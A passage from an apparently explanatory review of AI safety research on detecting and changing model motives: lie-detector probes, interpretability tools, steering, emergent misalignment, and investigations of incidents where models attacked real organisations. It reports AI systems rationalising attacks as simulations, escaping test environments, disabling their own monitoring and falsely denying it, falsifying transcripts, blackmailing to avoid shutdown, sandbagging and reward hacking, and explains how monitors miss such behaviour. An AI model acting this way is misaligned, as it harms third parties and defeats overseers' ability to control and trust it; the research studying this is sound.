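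They used the corrected labels to train Gemma 3 27B to read a transcript and judge whether it contained a lie. This detector reads text, not activations, but it failed on new material much as the probes did. Its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it had trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Adding more varied training data didn't help. The probes in *Telling FIBS*, by contrast, were still improving when the researchers ran out of data, but those probes read activations and were tested differently.

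Smith and colleagues give an example of how a response can be mislabelled as a lie. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses and says that a correct answer will help to build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B picks a wrong answer, then explains that it did so to disrupt the user's plan. A researcher who looked only at the chosen letter would miss this explanation and record a lie. When Cooney and colleagues checked a later dataset of this type, their automated reviewer disagreed with 34 per cent of the labels on supposed lies.

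Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and think each is useful but incomplete. Labels based on the chain of thought can't show whether a detector works on deception that a model doesn't write down. Researchers who train a known belief into a model must still check that the model holds it. Detectors built on simple lies may also work on strategic ones, but nobody can test this without examples of strategic lies.

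### When deception is rare

Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of deceptive acts and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest ones. If one act in 10,000 is deceptive, a million acts include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest acts. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or one in 102, are correct.

A second check with the same error rates can help a great deal. The table shows what happens if the developer acts only when both checks raise an alarm.

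| Checks on a million acts | Deceptive acts flagged | Honest acts flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| Two checks with independent errors | 98 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |
| Two checks, the second repeating a tenth of the probe's false alarms | 98 | 1,000 | About 1 in 11 |
| Two checks, the second repeating half of them | 98 | 5,000 | About 1 in 52 |

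Even when the two checks make some of the same errors, the second has to examine only about 1 per cent of the acts, so it can be slow and expensive, such as a review by a strong language model or a person.

Real checks probably make some of the same mistakes. Natarajan and colleagues cite work showing that probes often flag fiction and role-play, which could also confuse a monitor that reads the text. Two checks may also miss the same lies. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions, so a developer who used one to monitor another would miss many of the falsehoods in its answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes detected such falsehoods well in all but the smallest model tested, which is a reason to combine a probe with a text monitor instead of using two text monitors.

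EleutherAI measured how much the knowledge of two models can overlap. When one model didn't know the answer to a trivia question, the other also failed about 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 23 per cent across all questions. This overlap helped a judge guess when another model was falsely claiming ignorance, but it also means two judges are likely to be ignorant about the same things.

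Improving the probe itself would be another solution, but it would be hard to prove that it had worked. In this example, a single probe would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent for half of its alarms to be right. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74 per cent of the labels in their dataset are wrong, even though they checked them carefully. With that many wrong labels, researchers couldn't distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent from one many times higher.

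As with the NLA descriptions, false alarms add up. If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent per step and errors are independent, an agent that takes 50 honest steps has about a 39 per cent chance of triggering at least one. Goodfire mentions a recent Anthropic investigation that involved 481 million transcripts. A rate of 1 per cent per transcript would have produced nearly five million false alarms.

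A much larger share of a monitor's alarms is correct when the misbehaviour is common. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, as in the lowest of Goodfire's figures, 99 out of 100 alarms from the same probe would be correct.

### Detecting an act and detecting a motive

Suppose Model B, whose only aim is to make the tests pass, hard-codes an answer and tells the user that it has fixed the function. A perfect lie detector would flag that statement, but it would also flag the same statement from a model that lied because its instructions told it to hide a shortcut, or from one that wanted to avoid disappointing the user. The detector's output would be the same for all three models, even though they would behave differently in other situations. On an ordinary bug that Model B can fix properly, it has nothing to lie about, so the detector would flag nothing even though the motive is still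 there.

Developers can still use a lie detector to investigate motives by asking the model about them, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. But they have to ask about the right motive, and the model has to know it has that motive. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model to have bad goals that it couldn't report even if it were honest, because it wouldn't be aware enough of them. Something like this may explain the AUROC of 0.63 for the model that deliberately did badly at maths, which rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example, the model may not have believed it had the goal it was denying.

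A probe's result can also depend on the setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained another model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, but to behave normally with users of the free service. When the model denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94 per cent of the lies, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. With free users, it flagged 2 per cent of the same denials. A developer who started with odds of 9 to 1 that the model had no such goal could raise them to about 147 to 1 after an all-clear in the business setting, but an all-clear in the free setting would leave them at 9 to 1. The probe may have been working correctly in both cases, since the model might not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn against relying on probes to audit a model before release, because a dangerous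 persona may not be active during the audit.

Training a model against the detector, as *Avoiding AI Deception*, another FAR.AI publication, explains, can teach either honesty or evasion.

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tried to identify a motive without waiting for a lie. The method reads text, not activations. It uses a base model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't yet had the training that turns it into a chatbot. Amram told a chatbot, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should act helpfully. It then answered everyday questions such as what to do about a lazy member of a group project. After filtering out anything suspicious, Amram gave each answer x to the base model and calculated

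log P(x | description A) − log P(x | description B)

where P is the probability that the base model would write that answer after reading a description of the assistant. Description A might be of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and B of one with no secret. A positive result favours A. The evidence from one answer is weak, so Amram added up the results for 30.

This method distinguished the secretly harmful chatbot from an ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.94. When Amram instead asked models which instructions had produced the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the chatbot itself 0.36. The method also distinguished a secret wish to harm the user from a secret wish to befriend them, with an AUROC of 0.88, so it detected more than the presence of a secret.

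Unlike a probe, this method needs no labelled examples and no access to the internals of the model under investigation. But it needs a list of possible motives, and a vague description doesn't work well. For example, "has a hidden intention" also picked out a chatbot that had instructions to love owls and nothing to hide. Amram tested only small models, whose motives came from written instructions rather than training.

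The instruction may not have given the chatbot a harmful motive either. In a separate test, Amram gave the instructed chatbot opportunities to do harm, and an AI judge rated its answers harmful no more often than the ordinary chatbot's. The base model had detected an instruction to want something, but there was no sign that the instruction changed how the chatbot ranked its options when it had a real choice.

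## Audits and incident investigations of real systems

Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. Nobody had planted a motive for the auditors to find, but the model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising this. To check, the researchers looked for patterns in its activations that went with evaluation awareness and suppressed them by steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations). Misbehaviour then rose in some of the tests, according to the system card, the report that Anthropic publishes with a new model.

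An ordinary behavioural test couldn't have produced this result, because nobody can ask a model to forget that it has recognised a test. The result suggests that the normal scores made Sonnet 4.5 look somewhat safer than it would be in a situation it believed was real. It is less clear why the model behaved worse. Suppressing the patterns may have made it treat the scenarios as real, or may have removed something else they carried, such as a sense that the situation was ethically loaded. The result also doesn't identify a motive, since a model that behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test might be hiding a goal or might just be less careful.

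In the 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the NLA descriptions about misleading a grader came from a task that forbade macros, shortcuts that stand for a longer series of commands. The model's written reasoning didn't mention a plan to mislead the grader. The descriptions come closer to naming a motive than anything in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, but they did not come from an intervention. A model that was only working out what the grader would count as a macro might produce similar activations, and so might Model A, the coding model that tries to do what the user asked.

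### Attacks on real companies during exercises

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's computers. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs by four models. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

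Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that all this was a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic also told Congress in a letter that the incidents weren't evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

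Mythos 5 might have been trying to avoid harm but been mistaken about where it was, or it might have put finishing the task first and accepted whatever belief let it carry on. These were the two main possibilities, and its actions would look the same in both cases.

Anthropic's researchers first examined Mythos 5's belief about whether the systems were real. They showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received during the incident separately, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Part of that gap may be reasonable, since the original model had been told in its instructions that there was no internet, and the copies saw only isolated results. But the copies' judgements show that Mythos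 5 could recognise the evidence.

They then edited the transcript shortly before harmful actions and let the model continue from there.

| Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real | Said it might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but carried on about as often as before |
| Added a plain statement that it had reached a live system | Never went ahead by the original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated alternative |
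| Added a reminder of the task's limits as the latest message | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |

The results fit a model that gives some weight to harming real people but lets any remaining doubt about whether they are real count in favour of finishing the task. A false belief alone would not explain the results, because the first change should then have made the model stop more often. The second change should have made no difference if the model didn't care at all whether its targets were real.

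Its answers to questions fit this too. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent. It admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time when they described the question as a private note, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic calls the pattern biased reasoning and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

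### What the activations added

Anthropic also used two white-box tools, an NLA and the template lens (T-lens), to check whether Mythos 5's internal state matched its words. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in ordinary text.

The T-lens picked up words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated but contained no such words themselves. The rate in similar text was 8.2 per cent, so a signal at any one position is only about 1.4 times as likely in a sentence about the simulation, which is weak evidence. More strikingly, of 234 actions where the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, 44 had an NLA description suggesting that it was real.

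One of these NLA descriptions referred to a "real" checkout page that had just loaded, while the model's text called the page simulated. The model may have believed the page was real without saying so. But "real" might also mean that the page worked instead of returning an error, a concept the model would also need in a good simulation. Researchers could test which reading is right by running the NLA on a model that knows it is exploring a convincing simulation.

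The researchers also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them, about 4 per cent, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, for instance "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic's harmless explanation is that the NLA may only have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and the model would probably have continued afterwards.

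Anthropic judged the internal evidence inconclusive on its own but "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its beliefs. It put more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### Similar attacks, different reasons

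The other incidents show how much a single transcript can mislead. An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a replica and attacked systems near its original target, then recognised a real company's name and stopped. When the researchers replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. The original transcript is therefore weaker evidence that the model cared about real victims than it seems when read alone.

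The model backed off every time the investigators started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they started it with a statement that the situation was simulated. When they changed the instructions to let it give up without a penalty, it always did so soon after its original target went offline. Having no penalty-free way to give up may therefore have mattered as much as whether the model believed the victims were real.

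NLAs gave another hint of possible rationalisation. The researchers asked the model 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no in 225 answers but continued the task in 210 of those, usually arguing that the target was simulated. A steady rationalisation signal appeared in 10 of the 210. The researchers found no such signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, but this comparison may be weak because it may have included only the 15 remaining answers. A signal that appears about 5 per cent of the time would be absent from all 15 about half the time by chance.

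Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. When researchers interrupted it to ask, it answered 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and 75 per cent of the time that it had authorisation. Stronger evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still acted against the company in about two thirds of replays. A notice on the system that access wasn't permitted cut this to 23 per cent of replays, in nearly all of which the model's actions were limited to reading, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

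Opus 4.7 seems to have carelessly assumed it had permission, while Mythos 5 seems to have conveniently assumed the target wasn't real. A developer who saw only the break-ins might have tried the same fix for both, but making it obvious that the target was real would not have stopped Opus 4.7. Researchers learned this by editing transcripts and asking questions, without needing the activations.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

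The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into software that a real person maintained, and created fake accounts to pressure them. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

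During long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited one of these summaries to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the situation.

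After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it kept attacking in every observed run, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. The results may differ because of where the evidence appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest result, while Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a long summary. Anthropic's reminders also lost much of their effect after a few turns.

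Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. In one, the model found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument the researchers saw supported the conclusion that allowed the attack.

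The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the maintainer really was a person, and a model arguing for that conclusion had good arguments and less need of bad ones. The combination of bad arguments and continued attacks is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model's motive was to complete the assigned task, but say this is difficult to analyse. They relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either, since both come from the model under investigation.

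The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Of two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. These later models may be better motivated, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, whose reasoning raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers therefore couldn't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Suppressing evaluation awareness, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would be a natural way to investigate this.

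### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning, plus a message board.

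Henry found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91 pages or in OpenAI's 51-page report. Somebody at OpenAI could still have examined the internals privately. But METR wrote that it couldn't query the main model involved, an unreleased research model, and that OpenAI had said its own researchers couldn't either.

Lack of access to the model was a more basic obstacle for METR and Redwood than lack of an NLA. Anthropic learned most about its models by replaying their transcripts with changes, which nobody can do without the model. METR and Redwood could establish what the agents did and what they wrote about it, but couldn't test which changes would have stopped the agents. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and couldn't rule out that it had missed more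 skilful attempts.

Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read its internals. Henry argues that a model can defeat behavioural tests by behaving differently when watched, but that this doesn't obviously stop people from reading what it is computing. Henry also concedes that the tools are at an early stage. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that most techniques work poorly on large models acting over long periods, as in this incident. In Anthropic's investigation, even a team with full access and its own tools got only weak hints from the activations.

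In its report, OpenAI favours the simpler remedy of monitoring written reasoning. It says its current monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That warning would have been enough to stop the attack without anyone knowing the motive.

In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reports that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. An over-persistent agent should leave the monitoring alone when it doesn't obstruct the task, while an agent that prefers less oversight might weaken it even then. Replaying the cases and changing only whether the monitoring obstructs the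 task could help distinguish these explanations.

### Written reasoning as a weakening source

All of these investigations relied on the chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it a unique opportunity to check models for an intent to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, by December 2026, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening in pre-release tests.

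A model's written reasoning can mislead even when there is plenty of it. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, itself a language model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. Mythos 5 had stated that everything was simulated, and the monitor therefore treated the activity as permitted and flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

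But a monitor that ignores the reasoning can also miss attacks. With the unreleased research model, the same monitor flagged nothing when it was given only the actions and results. It caught the attack with the reasoning included only because the model had noticed and described the harm it was causing. A developer who ran the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents, but only by treating the reasoning as one source of evidence among others.

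In 89 per cent of its runs in the UK AISI scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its results were fabricated, which was true because the researchers were simulating everything. So even if its reasoning was honest, the researchers were unsure how it would behave on a real network. They excluded it from their replays of the incident for a similar reason.

### METR's review of a risk report

Developers have to combine evidence like this into a judgement about whether a model is safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in its models. It gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training these models received, and the alignment assessment. Two of the arguments support a rating of "unlikely" and two support "somewhat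 unlikely", so the "very unlikely" rating depends on combining them.

The combined strength of the four arguments depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each argument would multiply the odds of a safe model by three. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds by 81. If they all rest on one mistaken assumption, such as that models rarely recognise tests, together they may multiply the odds by little more than three. The report does list unexpectedly common evaluation awareness among its limitations. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report also raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

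In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions during the publication process. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

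Because the reviewers never examined the models, this kind of review can find a gap in an argument but not a motive that the original auditors missed. This limit matters because Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. METR's separate investigation of Anthropic's four incidents has wider access, including to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information.

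### Case reports without ground truth

Incidents have one advantage over experiments with planted motives, because nobody planted whatever drove Mythos 5, and it was active in a leading model working for hours on a hard task. One such case proves that ordinary training can produce a model that attacks real systems while writing that they are fake. It can't show how often this happens. Investigators also choose cases because something has visibly gone wrong, so they would miss a model with a bad motive that never caused an incident.

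The methods ranked much as they did in AuditBench, where prompting techniques generally beat white-box tools. In the incidents, replayed transcripts gave the clearest evidence about motives, and the activations added hints. NLAs had done better on the model trained to exploit its reward model, but that model had been trained on documents describing its motive. Mythos 5 presumably had not, so there may have been no ready-made description for an NLA to recover.

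The planted-motive experiments also provide an error rate, which the incident reports lack. Suppose all 2,430 of Mythos 5's reassuring answers were rationalisations, and the NLA signalled this in 103 of them, or about 4 per cent. If it also signalled rationalisation in 1 per cent of sincere answers, each signal would multiply the odds of rationalisation by about four, but if it did so in 4 per cent, the signals would not be evidence of rationalisation. Researchers could measure both rates by training one model to argue for whatever lets it finish a task and another to be honestly mistaken about where it is, then running the same NLA procedure on both.

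## Experiments in changing motives

A developer who reads a model's motive correctly still needs a way to change it. Even a reliable sign that Mythos 5 was rationalising wouldn't have stopped it from attacking anyone. Researchers have tried to change motives by altering a model's activations while it runs and by retraining it.

### Pushing on the activations

Steering replaces an activation h, at a chosen layer, with

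h + αv

The vector v stands for some trait, and the number α sets how hard to push. A negative α pushes away from the trait. Researchers usually find v from contrasting examples. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, instructed models to show a trait such as flattery, then instructed them not to, and calculated

v = (average activation in answers with the trait) − (average activation in answers without it)

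Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and flattering answers averaged (3, 1) while plain ones averaged (1, 1). Subtracting the plain average from the flattering one cancels whatever the two sets share and gives v = (2, 0). With α at 0.5, adding αv to an activation of (1, 2) gives (2, 2). Goodfire found its direction for reward hacking by the same kind of subtraction.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic built directions in this way from descriptions of character traits and called them persona vectors. A developer can use the same vector to monitor a trait and to control it. To monitor it, the developer calculates h · v ÷ |v|, which measures how far an activation points in the trait's direction, and watches whether the number rises during a conversation or over a training run.

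To prevent a trait, Chen and colleagues added that trait's vector while the model trained on data that would have taught it the trait, then removed the vector before using the model. Suppose ordinary training on the data would change the weights so that they moved activations 5 units further towards flattery. If the vector already supplies the 5 units, the weights don't need to change, and the finished model is no more flattering than before. If the vector supplies only 1 unit, the weights may change to supply the other 4. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses this preventative steering as a baseline, tried values of 1 and 5 for α.

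Steering a model after training can have side effects. In Anthropic's experiments, steering against a trait this way also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge, though preventative steering lowered them less. In AuditBench, honesty steering made models claim faults they didn't have.

Steering also changes some traits much more than others. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits on two small open models and had an AI judge score the answers from 0 to 100. At full strength, steering raised scores for general personality traits in Qwen3-8B by 21 points on average. It raised scores for nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being goal-oriented, opportunistic or ethical, by less than 4 points.

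Those nine are the closest to motives, but the result doesn't show that steering can't change motives. Zeng and colleagues only tried to raise the models' scores, which were already at least 70 on all nine, so there was little room for an increase. In addition, the judge scored what the models said they would do, not what they did.

Failing to find a vector doesn't show that a trait is absent either. The other model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the "evil" examples needed for the subtraction. When the researchers took a vector from a retrained version of the model and added it to the original, the trait appeared, although the model still sometimes refused in its chain of thought.

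### Editing a description

An NLA allows narrower edits, because a researcher can change a few words in its description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the reconstructor turn both the original and the edited description into activations, and took the difference, Δ. They then replaced the model's activation with

h + α|h| × (Δ ÷ |Δ|)

Dividing by |Δ| keeps only the direction of the edit, and multiplying by |h| scales the push to the size of the original activation.

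In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions containing a formula that paid a small reward for even numbers. A user then asked for a random odd number. Without the formula, Opus always gave an odd number. With it, Opus almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. NLA descriptions suggested that Opus internally represented both the reward for even numbers and a suspicion that it was being tested. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions and applied the resulting vector at a single symbol of the instructions. Opus then gave an odd number more often than when they applied a random vector, and it still always answered with a number.

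They also repeated the experiment in which a model plans to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may matter more at another layer, it may be spread over several words, or the reconstructor may have lost part of it.

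The number edit is the more convincing of the two, even though Opus's behaviour on that prompt was brittle. The edited rhyme contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made the model more likely to write "mouse". The number edit didn't mention odd numbers. It changed what the model took the formula to mean, and the model's choice of number changed as a result.

### A different choice with the same goal

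That is also the reason to doubt that the edit changed Opus's motive. If Opus was ranking its answers by reward, then once it believed that even numbers earned a penalty, it would choose an odd number for the same reason it had chosen an even one before. The edit would have changed its belief about which numbers were rewarded, but not its criterion for choosing between them.

A further experiment could separate the two. Researchers could keep the edit in place and add a second formula that rewards answers in French, while the user asks for English. The model would answer in French if it still ranked answers by reward, and in English if it now ranked them by the user's wishes. Steering against evaluation awareness in the Sonnet 4.5 audit left a similar doubt, because it may have changed only the model's beliefs about its situation.

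The edit was also temporary, because it affected one symbol in one prompt and left the network's weights unchanged. A developer could make a push permanent by adding the vector at every word, which is mathematically the same as changing a constant in the network. But this would apply the same push to every input, whether or not the trait was relevant.

Model B behaves like Model A until the tests and the user's wishes conflict. To change Model B's motive, a developer would have to change how it decides between the two, in payroll software as well as in web pages, without changing what it knows about tests. Nobody has shown that steering can do this.

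### Narrow training with broad effects

Training changes the weights, so its effects last. But a developer controls only the examples and the scoring, and the model may learn much more from them than the developer intended.

In an extreme case from 2025, other researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with deliberately insecure answers, and the model started to give malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

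The effect also appeared when OpenAI researchers trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so it conveys far less about how a malicious assistant talks than thousands of written examples do. They infer that training probably drew on something the model already represented.

To look for it, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features and compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active, steered with each, and kept the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed them. The change in its activity also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones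 without error.

This suggests how training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior more broadly. A model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, including villains and sarcastic advisers. Making one of them more prominent is an easy way for the model to get better at writing bad car advice, but it also brings out the character's other habits. The explanation is incomplete, since the toxic persona increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of any misaligned model.

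The reading also gave an early warning. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the behavioural test still found no misbehaviour. Misbehaviour appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on real coding problems, which resembles Model B. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests.

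Wang and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that this was an easy case for a reading tool. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could provoke it at will, and had a copy of the model from just before a short, narrow round of training. Such training may also leave unusually clear traces, as with planted motives.

A small amount of further training undid most of the damage. After the misaligned model trained on about 120 examples of secure code, almost none of its answers were malicious. After it trained on a similar amount of correct health advice instead, 0.5 per cent were. Although its malicious character had mostly gone, the model trained on health advice kept some of the original habit and was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

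A remedy can also hide the problem. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a method roughly like preventative steering, but with a written instruction instead of a vector. Researchers put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure coding example during training, then removed it. The models were much less misaligned in standard tests. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that when researchers trained GPT-4.1 this way, the misalignment returned under some harmless instructions, such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". The training had evidently made the bad behaviour depend on context without removing it.

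### Teaching reasons

Anthropic has tried to put the same tendency to good use by teaching a model good reasons in one setting and testing it in a very different one. It wanted to eliminate behaviour seen in fictional scenarios where a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs, according to Anthropic.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4, then measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

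| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals of similar temptations (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same kind of refusals, with more ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| More of these reasoned refusals (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

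The AI resisted temptation in every example used for the second and third rows. The main difference was that the answers used for the third row more often explained why. This is good evidence that developers can influence which motive a model learns from a behaviour, as well as whether it learns the behaviour.

The advice data are more striking because the user has the dilemma in those conversations and the model has nothing to gain or lose, so the data couldn't have taught the model to recognise the test scenarios by their form. Sonnet 4 also couldn't have learned about the scenarios in its initial training, which ended before Anthropic published them. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

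Training a model directly on scenarios like the tests improved its scores, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. The model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. The training had not made the model much safer, and it had made the test less useful.

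None of this required reading the model's goals, which is some evidence against Carlsmith's assumption that write access needs read access, at least for very crude changes. But the developers could check the change only by watching the model's behaviour. The new answers could come from a model that cares about the reasons it gives, or from one that has learned to write an ethical analysis whenever it notices a dilemma and then acts on it. The second model might still do harm if it failed to notice a dilemma or convinced itself that there was none.

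Mythos 5 shows why the difference matters. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic had applied these techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5, so it presumably applied them to Mythos 5. Anthropic also reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in the test. Yet Mythos 5 attacked real systems while arguing that they were simulated. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack in training tasks that encouraged it.

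### Training against a reading

Penalising a model whenever a tool flags a bad motive can teach the model to avoid being flagged without removing the motive.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentive for an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Breaking the rule pays whenever

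R − dP > r

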